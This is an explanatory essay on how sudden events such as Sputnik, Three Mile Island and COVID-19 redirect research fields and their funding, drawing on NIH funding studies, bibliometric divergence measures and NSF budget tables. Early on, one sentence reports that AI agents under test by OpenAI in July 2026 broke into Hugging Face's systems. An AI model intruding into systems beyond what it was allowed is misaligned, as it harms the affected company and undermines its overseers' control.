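# How sudden outside events redirect research fields and their funding, and whether an AI accident would do the same

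## How research fields choose their subjects, and how a sudden change is measured

A research field is a group of people who work on related questions, share methods and draw on the same funding sources. Fields usually change direction slowly, as results accumulate and one generation of researchers trains the next. Occasionally an outside event speeds this up. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States expanded its support for science, and when COVID-19 spread in 2020, scientists from many disciplines turned to the new virus within months. A shock is a sudden event outside a field's normal course of research that changes the demands made on the field. Shocks include accidents in the use of the field's own product. A reorientation is a lasting change that a shock causes in what a field studies, who works in it or who pays for it.

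In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An accident like that might redirect AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Whether it does depends partly on who sets the field's direction in normal times.

### Who steers research in ordinary times

Funders have the most visible influence on what a field studies. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, gives out money by two routes. Most scientists propose their own ideas and compete in open rounds. The agency also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for a topic its staff have chosen, often because they see a gap in what it already funds. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, describes both routes in detail.

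Reviewers then decide which proposals deserve the money, and applicants write with them in mind. *Supercharging Biomedical Science at the National Institutes of Health*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that young scientists propose safe research that will pass review easily because universities judge them by their publications. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020) similarly argue in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* that scientists do more incremental work and less exploration when employers reward them for citations. Their argument rests on a simple model of how scientific ideas age, so it shows how the incentive could work but does not establish how large the effect is.

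Employers can also reassign researchers. For *Why researchers change direction*, Josie Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers, several of whom mentioned institutions that moved malaria researchers onto COVID-19. Her interviewees also changed course for less dramatic reasons, such as a failed experiment, a chance finding or a conversation with a collaborator. One of them compared some funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

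The last influence is what researchers already know and own. One piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. Years of specialised training also shape which ideas scientists notice and how well they can judge them.

### What it costs to move a scientist

Myers tried to measure how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. He used the targeted calls, each of which offered roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. About 140,000 scientists could have answered them. For each of more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, Myers recorded the money on offer, how closely the call resembled the scientist's earlier publications, and whether the scientist applied. An algorithm scored the resemblance, giving more weight to rare terms that both texts used often. On average, the chance that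 a scientist applied to a given call was about 5.5 in 10,000.

More money makes an application likelier, and greater distance between a scientist's work and the call makes it less likely. The price is the ratio of these two effects, which gives the amount of money that makes up for a given distance. A generous call also attracts more rivals, who lower what each applicant can expect to win. Myers therefore predicted the number of competitors for each call from how close other scientists' work lay to it, and held that number constant. In one version of the estimate, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in similarity added 17.5 applications per 10,000 pairs, while a rise of one standard deviation in the money on offer added 4.1.

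Myers reported in the working paper that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding (the award multiplied by the chance of winning it), or about $1 million more a year. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the paper's abstract in *The elasticity of science* (2018).

One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers illustrates it with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Its options for the next project, spaced one standard deviation apart, include a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. An outsider would call all of these projects virology. Myers later estimated that a change of 30%, which he says is common in the data, would require an expected sum of about $4 million, well above what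 any of the agency's usual grants pays.

He also examined what the winners went on to publish. NIH reviewers score proposals by scientific area, but institutes organised by disease hold the money, so two equally good proposals can depend on different budgets. Myers compared such proposals to separate the effect of the grant from the quality of the applicant. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. In the published abstract, Myers adds that more productive scientists seem to pursue these targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

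These figures describe modest funding calls in ordinary times. They may also combine scientists' reluctance to move away from their own work with other reasons for avoiding neglected areas, since NIH staff told Myers that they often aim calls at such areas. A national emergency can bring urgency, prestige and orders from employers as well as more money, and the figures do not measure the effects of those other pressures.

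The study suggests that researchers whose work is already close to a topic will move to it first. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. New money for a topic will therefore mostly reach these researchers. After a shock, a field can grow quickly if many researchers work on related subjects. If few do, it has to wait for newcomers to train or pay heavily for researchers to pivot, which means moving to a subject distant from their earlier work. Pivots also tend to reduce researchers' impact.

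Barriers other than money also keep outsiders from entering a field. Myers cites research by the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues on fields whose leading figures died unexpectedly. Scientists from neighbouring fields moved in afterwards because a barrier had gone, although nobody had offered them a special grant.

### From an event to a budget

Political scientists have studied how sudden events reach the people who write budgets. Thomas Birkland, an American scholar of disaster policy, uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or suggests worse harm to come, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Because both learn of it together, officials who would rather leave the problem alone lose the chance to settle it quietly, and groups that have complained about it for years gain an audience.

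Attention alone does not change policy. John Kingdon, in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, described problems, proposals and politics as three largely independent streams. Specialists develop proposals whether or not anyone in power is interested. Occasionally a pressing problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, creating a short period in which a proposal can pass, which Kingdon called a policy window.

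The window for passing new policy after an event closes quickly, and a serious research programme takes a long time to design. So the measure that passes was often drafted before the event, perhaps for a different problem. The event may determine when the money arrives, while much of what it pays for was settled in those earlier drafts. A case study that begins on the day of the event will therefore overstate the event's influence on what was funded.

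Members of Congress can ask the NIH to study particular topics through language that accompanies its annual funding bill, and they did this for Zika during the outbreak of 2016–17. The NIH then issued a targeted call for a Zika vaccine, but Myers notes that the call also covered countermeasures against a range of other pathogens, including drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses. The NIH had diluted the request from Congress with its own plans, which Myers regards as typical.

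### Displacement, relabelling and the prior trend

Three things can make a shock look larger, or more beneficial, than it was.

Displacement is the loss of other research when money, people or attention move to the new priority. For example, the malaria researchers in Coburn's interviews did no malaria research during the months they spent on COVID-19. A count of COVID-19 papers would show the increase in COVID-19 research but not this loss.

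Relabelling means describing existing work in the terms of the new priority without changing its substance. Suppose a laboratory builds sensors that detect spoiled food. After an attack with dangerous bacteria, it might present the same sensors in its next grant application as a defence against bioterrorism. The statistics would then show a new biodefence project, though the laboratory's work had not changed. Myers's estimates give a reason to expect relabelling, since it is far easier to describe work differently than to change subject.

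The prior trend is the course funding or output was on before the shock. If a field's grants have been growing by 10% a year and stand at $100 million, they would reach $110 million next year without any event. If they reach $115 million after an event, the event can account for only $5 million of the rise. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the event would appear to account for all $15 million.

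An interrupted time series is a common way to take the trend into account. The analyst fits a line to the years before the event, extends it, and measures how far later figures depart from it, through either an immediate step or a change in slope. Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, used this method to study scholars who left Ukraine and Russia after the conflict began in 2014. Because papers take time to appear, Ding repeated the analysis with a one-year delay. The immediate step was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both countries, but the slope changed, and yearly departures afterwards rose by about 407 scholars a year for Ukraine and 782 for Russia. A test only for sudden jumps could miss this kind of change.

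### Measuring jumps in the mix of disciplines

In *The geopolitics of knowledge* (2026), Vorobeva, Lenormand and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find such jumps. They kept about 80 million papers from 1970 to 2023 from OpenAlex, a large open database of scholarly publications, and assigned each to one of 252 disciplines. For every year, they calculated each discipline's share of the world's output, counting only papers whose authors all worked in the same country, and then measured how much the shares differed from the previous year's.

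Their main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write P for the shares in one year, Q for the shares in the next, and M for the average of the two. Then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

D(P, M) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The sum runs over all disciplines. The result is zero when the two years have identical shares and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they have no discipline in common.

In a hypothetical world with three disciplines, medicine has 50% of the papers in the first year, physics 30% and engineering 20%. In the second year, medicine falls to 40%, physics stays at 30% and engineering rises to 30%. The two-year average shares are 45% for medicine, 30% for physics and 25% for engineering.

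- For the first year, D = 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.45) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.30) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.25) ≈ 0.0081.
- For the second year, D = 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.45) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.30) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.25) ≈ 0.0076.
- Half of each, added together, gives a divergence of about 0.0078.

If only one percentage point had moved from medicine to engineering, the divergence would have been about 0.00009. A shift ten times as large produces a divergence about 90 times as large, so a peak on a chart of this measure makes the change in shares look much larger than it was.

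Vorobeva and colleagues add a second measure, the tree-Wasserstein distance, which gives more weight to a shift between distant disciplines (from physics to medicine, say) than between closely related ones. Both measures are low in most years but peak around 1987, 2002 and 2020. They connect these peaks with the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and COVID-19.

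The evidence offered for the connection is which disciplines and countries changed most. Around 1987, the disciplines included nuclear physics and toxicology, and the changes were concentrated in a few countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Germany and Japan. In 2002, the disciplines included electrical engineering, computer networks, signal processing, aerospace engineering and artificial intelligence, and more than forty countries showed unusual changes. In 2020, infectious diseases and modelling stood out in both rich and poor countries.

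### Did September 11 cause the jump of 2002?

The 2002 peak is the largest of the three and has the weakest explanation. Vorobeva and colleagues attribute it to defence money, which in their account spread through international funding networks and turned engineers towards surveillance and security, but they acknowledge that their analysis includes no funding data. They support the claim that defence research money rose by citing an OECD statistical release from March 2026, whose title refers to current budgets.

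The dates are also a problem. In the less than sixteen months between the attacks and the end of 2002, a government would have had to approve the money and run a competition for it, and the winners would have had to do the research and get it reviewed and published. Some work could have moved faster, because engineers publish much of their research at conferences and laboratories with defence contracts could have changed course without a new grant. The disturbance also runs into 2003, which allows more time. Even so, much of what appeared in 2002 must have begun before the attacks, some of it during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which would have favoured several of the same disciplines. Spending on biodefence also grew after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, but the disciplines named for this peak are in engineering and computing.

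A change in the database could produce the same pattern even if no researcher changed subject. Suppose the three disciplines had 1,000 papers in the first year: 500 in medicine, 300 in physics and 200 in engineering. The next year researchers write the same number on each subject, but the database begins to cover an engineering conference with 250 papers. Engineering's recorded share rises from 20% to 36%, and the divergence is about 0.016, twice that of the earlier example.

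OpenAlex did change in 2002. Ding published yearly counts of all works in OpenAlex and of those with no information on the authors' country. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of works with a known country, and only these could be included in a comparison of national output.

| Year | All works | Works with a known country | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,531,505 | 1,269,123 | |
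| 2001 | 3,713,479 | 1,335,191 | +5% |
| 2002 | 4,317,823 | 1,715,328 | +28% |
| 2003 | 4,558,926 | 1,731,855 | +1% |
| 2004 | 4,975,956 | 1,857,720 | +7% |

The number of usable works rose by 28% in 2002 and then almost stopped growing, but world research did not grow this way. If the number had risen by 5% again in 2002, that year's total would have been about 310,000 works, or 18%, lower. If the extra works were disproportionately in engineering and computing, they could account for much of the peak. Ding does not break the counts down by discipline, so they cannot show whether this happened. Vorobeva and colleagues also applied a stricter filter, keeping only papers with a known affiliation for every author, so their set may have grown by a different amount.

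The gaps in affiliation data are probably uneven. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found papers for which OpenAlex had no affiliation text. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) cites earlier work that found missing institutions to be a particular problem for older articles and for some fields, such as art and history. A strict filter on affiliations therefore removes more papers from some disciplines than from others, and the balance between disciplines can change whenever the records improve.

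The geography does not show whether defence funding or new database records caused the change. Vorobeva and colleagues read the long list of countries as a sign of international defence funding, but a new batch of records in a database would also affect dozens of countries at once, and more easily than a US budget would. They read the absence of China and Russia as a sign that the change was mainly Western, but poor records could contribute to China's absence. *Beyond openness* (2025) reports that only 44% of the Chinese journal articles it examined in OpenAlex had a linked institution. For individual countries, Vorobeva and colleagues also pooled papers over rolling five-year periods, which makes it hard to tie a national change to a single year.

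They guard against other errors, for example by requiring a minimum number of papers per country, but they report no test for changes in coverage or for publication delay. Both tests are feasible. Researchers could recalculate the peak using only journals and conferences that OpenAlex covers in every year from, say, 1998 to 2006, or repeat the exercise in Scopus. Until someone does, it will be unclear whether September 11 explains the 2002 jump in the database.

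The peak around 1987 is more plausible, because the change was concentrated in countries that were close to the fallout or had strong nuclear research. But the disciplines that contributed to it also include virology and haematology, and AIDS research was expanding in the same years. Ding's counts begin in 2000, so they can't be used to check coverage that early.

Of the three, COVID-19 has the strongest case, because papers on the new virus are explicitly about the event that prompted them, and nobody could have written them before the outbreak. The size of the jump remains uncertain. By the same subtraction, works with a known country rose by 14% in 2020, twice the rate of the year before. OpenAlex also took much of its content from Microsoft Academic Graph, an older database that is no longer updated, as *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) notes.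 Some of the volatility that Vorobeva and colleagues found after 2020 may come from that change in data source.

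## Sputnik, 1957: a rival's success and the expansion of American science

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year the United States had a new space agency, a new military research agency and a law that paid to train scientists. But American science was growing fast before the launch, and some of what followed would have happened anyway.

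### What was already under way

Before the Second World War the federal government paid for little university research, and many scientists preferred it that way because they feared that government money would bring government control. The war changed this. In 1941 President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development under the engineer Vannevar Bush, who signed contracts with universities for military research. The office's spending rose from $6.4 million in fiscal year 1941 to $145.5 million in 1944, according to *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems* (Laird, 2020). MIT and Caltech received $200.4 million of the $323.3 million that went to universities in large contracts, but experience of this work spread more widely because MIT's radar laboratory borrowed staff from 69 colleges and universities.

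Bush wanted the funding to continue in peacetime, with scientists outside government deciding how to spend it. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted to direct research towards national needs and give other groups a say. Their dispute delayed the National Science Foundation (NSF) until 1950, and physicists hardly depended on it at first. The military provided 96% of the funding for basic physics at universities in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures compiled by Paul Forman and cited by the historian David Kaiser (2020) in a lecture at MIT. Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons complex, as military.

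Plans for missiles, satellites and education also predated Sputnik. The United States was already developing long-range missiles and had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Eisenhower and the intelligence agencies were weighing proposals for a reconnaissance satellite. In December 1950 Henry Smyth, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of scientists that the country had to plan its use of manpower for decades ahead. A former staff member of Carl Elliott, the Alabama congressman who drafted the 1958 education law, recalled in WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott had entered Congress hoping to create a scholarship for students.

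From 1954, newspapers reported that the Soviet Union was training far more scientists and engineers than the United States, usually "two to three times" as many. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) traced the figure to Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard. DeWitt had warned at length against simple comparisons, partly because many Soviet students took their degrees by post and never entered a laboratory. The ratio also combined engineering with agriculture and health but left out science and mathematics. Replacing agriculture and health with science and mathematics shrank the Soviet lead to a tenth of its size. In physics, DeWitt's own tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

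### The twelve months after the launch

The American public saw Sputnik as a sign of military danger, since a rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. Edward Teller, who designed nuclear weapons, said the country had lost a battle more important than Pearl Harbor, and others blamed the schools for the loss.

President Eisenhower was much calmer. Sputnik had crossed many borders without diplomatic protest, which set a useful precedent for the American spy satellites he hoped to launch. On October 8 a senior defence official, Donald Quarles, told him that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn", according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*. Eisenhower said nothing in public until the next day, when he congratulated the Soviet scientists. He could not explain his confidence without revealing secret intelligence, and his opponents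 took his silence for complacency. Yanek Mieczkowski's history concludes that Eisenhower was right in the long term but politically shortsighted, according to a review by David Luhrssen.

Scientists saw the launch as an opening. On October 15 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who had known Eisenhower at Columbia University, urged him to use Sputnik as a pretext for training more scientists. The director of the American Institute of Physics told colleagues that they had an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence public opinion. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, repeated DeWitt's ratio in radio talks. Kaiser found the scripts, on which Bethe had pencilled questions about where the number came from.

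Eisenhower conceded new agencies and more money, while still trying to limit both. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to manage advanced military research outside the rivalry between the armed services. ARPA worked at first mostly on space and missile defence. In July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, the civilian space agency. NASA opened on October 1 by taking over an existing aeronautics research body, including its laboratories and several thousand employees.

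In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for fields that Congress considered important for defence, mainly science, mathematics and engineering but also the study of foreign regions. In its first four years the act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships and helped half a million undergraduates. American universities were then awarding 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Kaiser compares this with the 1,750 new fellowships a year and concludes that the capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences rose by 70% overnight. That figure is probably too high, because some of the fellowships went to students in other subjects.

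### How far the money departed from its earlier course

The NSF's budget was growing before Sputnik and jumped after it. In the dollars of the time, the agency's funding rose from $49.5 million in fiscal 1958 to $132.9 million in fiscal 1959, according to *NSF By Account*, a table of its budget history. The figures below are in millions of 2018 dollars and show what the foundation committed each year, which can differ slightly from what Congress appropriated. The total includes administration. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1957 ended three months before the launch.

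| Fiscal year | Total | Research | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 60 | 34 | 14 |
| 1955 | 94 | 67 | 16 |
| 1956 | 117 | 79 | 26 |
| 1957 | 274 | 156 | 101 |
| 1958 | 340 | 188 | 132 |
| 1959 | 899 | 449 | 415 |
| 1960 | 1,058 | 590 | 425 |
| 1961 | 1,152 | 684 | 418 |
| 1962 | 1,700 | 1,129 | 512 |
| 1963 | 2,065 | 1,409 | 586 |
| 1964 | 2,255 | 1,526 | 652 |
| 1965 | 2,600 | 1,765 | 753 |
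| 1966 | 2,851 | 2,011 | 761 |
| 1967 | 2,761 | 1,946 | 732 |
| 1968 | 2,872 | 2,010 | 773 |
| 1969 | 2,374 | 1,608 | 676 |
| 1970 | 2,409 | 1,648 | 658 |
| 1971 | 2,459 | 1,831 | 520 |
| 1972 | 2,842 | 2,282 | 443 |
| 1973 | 2,768 | 2,356 | 282 |
| 1974 | 2,734 | 2,258 | 342 |
| 1975 | 2,661 | 2,231 | 284 |

In fiscal 1957, before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the budget more than doubled and its education portion almost quadrupled. Alarm about Soviet graduates was already in the newspapers and may have contributed to the increases.

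How much of the later growth to attribute to Sputnik depends on how one extends the earlier trend. Between 1954 and 1957 the foundation's budget rose by about $71 million a year. At that pace it would have reached about $416 million in 1959, less than half the actual figure. In percentage terms, the budget grew by about 65% a year over the same period. At that rate it would have reached about $750 million in 1959 and $1,240 million in 1960, more than the foundation actually committed in 1960. This second projection overstates the growth to expect from the earlier trend, because the foundation had started from almost nothing and no agency grows by 65% a year for long. Even so, the actual 1959 figure exceeds both projections, and education funding tripled that year.

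The NSF was a small part of federal science, and the wider figures show a different pattern. In constant dollars, military research and development grew by a factor of 2.4 between 1949 and 1957 and by a factor of 3.2 between 1957 and 1967. Civilian research and development grew by factors of 2.7 and 11.5 over the same periods. Laird says the earlier increases look meagre beside the later ones, but he compares eight years with ten. Annual military growth barely changed, going from about 11.6% to 12.3%. Annual civilian growth rose from about 13% to 28%, but only to about 16.5% if the space programme is excluded.

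Most of the acceleration was therefore in space. Even there, later Soviet successes contributed. In 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human in orbit. The comparison of rates may understate Sputnik's effect, however, because the Korean War raised military spending in the early 1950s, and growth might have slowed after 1957 if Sputnik had not alarmed Congress.

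### Cause or occasion?

Historians disagree about how much Sputnik itself accomplished. In *The Sputnik Challenge*, Robert Divine describes a panic that had little to do with the real military balance. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, he argues that the panic still had a lasting effect on American life. On this reading, Sputnik mattered because it frightened people into supporting programmes they would otherwise have refused.

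Wayne Urban's history of the education act, *More than science and Sputnik*, gives more weight to the agendas of the politicians who passed it. Open Library's summary of the book adds that scientists had pressed for better science and mathematics teaching long before 1957. Kaiser reports that Barbara Clowse, an earlier historian of the act, called the Sputnik scare a "Trojan horse" for supporters of federal aid to education.

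There is strong evidence that plans for federal aid to education predated Sputnik. Elliott had wanted to help students for years, scientists had been complaining about shortages since at least 1950, and Rabi openly proposed using Sputnik as a pretext. But supporters of federal aid had failed for years to overcome the belief that education belonged to the states and local communities. They succeeded eleven months after the launch, with a law that had "defense" in its title. Sputnik opened a policy window, and without it they might have waited many more years or settled for less.

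Britain and Canada offer a rough test of whether Sputnik alone could have produced an expansion. The British also knew about Sputnik, yet over the following decade their universities increased their output of physics doctorates no faster than that of doctorates in general. In Canada, physics grew more slowly than other fields. Neither country was competing with the Soviet Union for military leadership, and neither passed a law like the American one. An expansion on the American scale seems to have needed a government that saw itself as competing with the Soviet Union, along with people who had proposals ready.

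Sputnik therefore affected some programmes more than others. It probably determined when the education act passed and how Congress justified it. It greatly enlarged the space programme, though some of the technology was already in development. It brought the NSF growth all at once that would otherwise have taken several years. It made little visible difference to the pace of military research.

Congress funded capability and speed because the shock was a competitor's achievement. It paid for rockets, laboratories and many more trained people. Sputnik had injured nobody and revealed no fault in the methods of American scientists, so Congress had no reason to ask physicists to study the dangers of their own work or to bring in psychologists and sociologists to examine their laboratories.

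### The boom in physics doctorates, and the collapse

In the 1930s, the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States was on course to double only every 18 years. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, as veterans returned to university with government support. Growth then levelled off for much of the 1950s and resumed soon after Sputnik. The number of American institutions awarding physics doctorates rose from 78 in 1960 to 148 in 1970. The baby boom does not explain the growth, because the share of Americans aged 25 to 29, the usual age for doctoral students, was falling while the number of doctorates rose.

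New funding takes years to increase the number of doctorates. A student who began with one of the new fellowships in 1959 would usually have finished around 1964, so most people who graduated in the first years after Sputnik had enrolled before it. The fellowships can't have drawn those students into physics, though they could have helped some of them finish.

Universities awarded more than 1,500 physics doctorates in 1968 and about 1,600 at the peak, according to a history published by Optica, the optics society. Kaiser dates the peak to 1971 and reports a 47% fall by 1980, which would leave about 850 a year. The Optica history gives a figure of roughly 1,000 for the end of the decade. Doctorates across all fields fell by only 8% from their peak.

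Jobs disappeared even faster. Until the mid-1960s, more employers than job-seekers registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service. In 1971, the service had 1,053 applicants and 53 jobs.

Kaiser compares the rise and fall to a speculative bubble, using a model by the economist Robert Shiller. In this account, the hype began with DeWitt's ratio, scientists and journalists amplified it, and the education act reinforced it by drawing in more students. The model fits the rise well, since people with a stake in expansion repeated a number that anyone could have checked in a published book.

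The fall looks less like a bubble. Investors in a bubble sell when they stop believing in its prices, whereas physics lost the support of its largest funder for several reasons at once. Pentagon auditors doubted that basic research at universities had been a good investment, and students protesting the Vietnam War objected to military money on campus. The government ended draft deferments for graduate students, which had kept many of them in university. Relations with the Soviet Union improved, and federal budgets tightened. Most of these changes would also have hurt a field that had expanded on the basis of correct statistics.

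Judging by the NSF's figures, support for training was more fragile than support for research. Between 1968 and 1975 the foundation's education spending fell by 63% in real terms, while its research spending dropped sharply in 1969 and then recovered to above its 1968 level. Some of the recovery may have come from the NSF taking over work that the Pentagon had stopped funding. The foundation's total budget in 1975 was still almost ten times its 1957 level, so by that measure the expansion lasted, although many of the physicists it had trained could not find jobs in physics.

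### What large classes did to quantum mechanics

Training on this scale also changed what students learned. Kaiser's *Quantum Legacies* (2020) traces the teaching of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. The theory usually predicts only the probability of a result, and physicists have argued since the 1920s about what this implies. In the 1930s, American teachers covered that argument in their courses. Robert Oppenheimer taught about two dozen students at a time at Berkeley and devoted nearly 20% of his lecture notes to such questions. Examiners at Caltech asked students what the equations meant physically.

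By the mid-1950s, first-year graduate courses in quantum mechanics typically had 40 to 60 students, and more than 100 at Berkeley and MIT. Teachers turned to standard calculations, which they could set and mark in large numbers. A Caltech student complained in 1953 that his study of paradoxes had been useless in the exam. Most of this change came during the post-war boom before Sputnik, though the expansion after 1957 helped to keep it in place.

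Two textbooks by former members of Oppenheimer's group show the difference. David Bohm's *Quantum Theory* (1951) discussed the conceptual puzzles at length and reached the theory's central equation on page 191. Leonard Schiff's *Quantum Mechanics* (1949) reached it on page 21 and offered an excellent set of calculation problems. Reviewers praised both, but Schiff's became the standard text. Class size was one reason. Another was that Bohm lost his post at Princeton and left the country after refusing to name names to a congressional committee investigating communists, and no publisher reissued his book during his lifetime.

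Kaiser's best evidence for the effect of class size comes from lecture notes written in the same period at different universities. In classes three times as large, teachers spent about one fifth as much of their time on conceptual questions. Lothar Nordheim, who had worked on the atomic bomb and would soon work on the hydrogen bomb, spent several lectures on these questions with a dozen students at Duke in 1950, so military work alone did not turn physicists away from philosophy. But teachers with little interest in the subject may also have gathered in the largest departments, and comparing lecture notes cannot rule that out.

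Large numbers of students also influenced research. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist whose work the department head considered more than adequate, because his topics were too difficult to divide into dissertations for the department's over 200 graduate students.

The number of papers also grew. The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, went from fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 to more than 30,000 in 1974. Senior members of the American Physical Society, which published it, resisted splitting the journal because they did not want to divide physics. They gradually gave in, and split it into four journals in 1970, the year submissions stopped growing.

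Physics became less open to women during the same decades. Women earned about one in six undergraduate physics degrees in the United States in the 1930s, and their share fell to about 4% after the war. Their share of doctorates fell from about 4% to 2%, according to Kaiser. This decline, like the change in teaching, began well before Sputnik, and the field's rapid growth did not reverse it.

When enrolments collapsed, some of the older style of teaching returned. The graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics that American physicists published between 1949 and 1979 contained 6,261 problems, and only about 10% of them asked students to discuss anything in words. In a 1976 textbook by three physicists at Rice University, more than half did. The timing supports Kaiser's explanation, though students' tastes and the politics of universities had also changed by then. At Stanford, where the number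 of new graduate students had halved since 1969, the physics department rewrote its main exam in 1972 so that 40% of the problems required short answers or essays, nearly double the earlier share. The same year it opened an informal seminar on "speculations in physics".

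## Three Mile Island, 1979: nuclear safety research takes in people and organisations

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost much of its cooling water, and about half of its core melted. Very little radiation escaped. In his book *Three Mile Island* (2004), J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, calls the accident the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation. Unlike Sputnik, the accident involved technology that the field itself had developed. Investigators traced it largely to problems that nuclear engineers had hardly studied, such as how operators read their instruments and how companies pass on warnings.

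### Safety research before the accident

American engineers designed reactors to survive a fixed list of accidents, using cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this approach as conservative and qualitative, since nobody could yet calculate how likely an accident was.

Research focused mainly on one type of accident, a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes. According to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, studies of heat, water flow and accidents, mostly large breaks, took up most of the NRC's $52 million research budget in fiscal 1975, its first year. About 40% of the money went to a laboratory in Idaho, where the agency was building a test reactor to stage such accidents.

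Operators can do little after a large break, because automatic pumps have to replace the water before anyone can work out what has happened. A small leak can develop over hours, which gives operators time to help or to make things worse. Many engineers assumed that a plant able to survive the largest break could also survive smaller ones, so research concentrated on large breaks and therefore left out operators.

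Specialists in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their work with machines, had noticed the gap. The National Research Council's *Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety* (1988) lists warnings from 1972 onwards, including critical reviews of five control rooms in 1976 and eighteen in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still spent only $340,000 on human-factors research in 1977 and $345,000 in 1978. The council thought the main reason was that the industry had carried over practices from coal and oil plants and assumed they would work equally well.

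The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 took a broader view of accidents. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine, a government official, spent three years and $3 million estimating how often a reactor would melt down. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into a chain of failures and multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose a small leak occurs once in 1,000 years of operation, and a plant has two emergency pumps, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and a leak without emergency water occurs once in 10 million years. If a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, the accident becomes about eleven times as likely. Analysts call this a common-cause failure and can easily miss it.

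When the NRC published the study, it announced that people living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the agency asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. The group considered the method the best available but found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because of common-cause failures, and that its summary was misleadingly reassuring.

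On January 18, 1979, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress the agency's response. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It still supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough, and it promised to consider changes to its research programme that would improve the data, including data on human behaviour. Risk assessment and human behaviour, the two subjects that would gain most from the accident, were therefore already on the NRC's agenda ten weeks before it happened.

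### A stuck valve and a misleading light

The reactor heated water under high pressure and pumped it through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, kept the pressure steady. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so operators judged it from the level in this tank.

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed, and no water got through for eight minutes.
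2. Pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve on the pressuriser opened, and automatic controls shut the reactor down, although its fuel continued to give off heat.
3. The relief valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the electrical signal to open it had stopped.
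4. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and emergency pumps began to replace it. As the pressure fell, some of the remaining water boiled, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser. Its level rose while the reactor was losing water.
5. The operators' training had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure. They saw the level rising and cut the emergency water sharply, less than five minutes into the accident.
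6. Water continued to escape for more than two hours, until someone closed a backup valve. By then the top of the core was uncovered and overheating.

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and nothing distinguished the important ones from the rest. HFES, the American society for human-factors specialists, says poor displays and inadequate training were among the direct causes of the operators' failure to recognise the leak.

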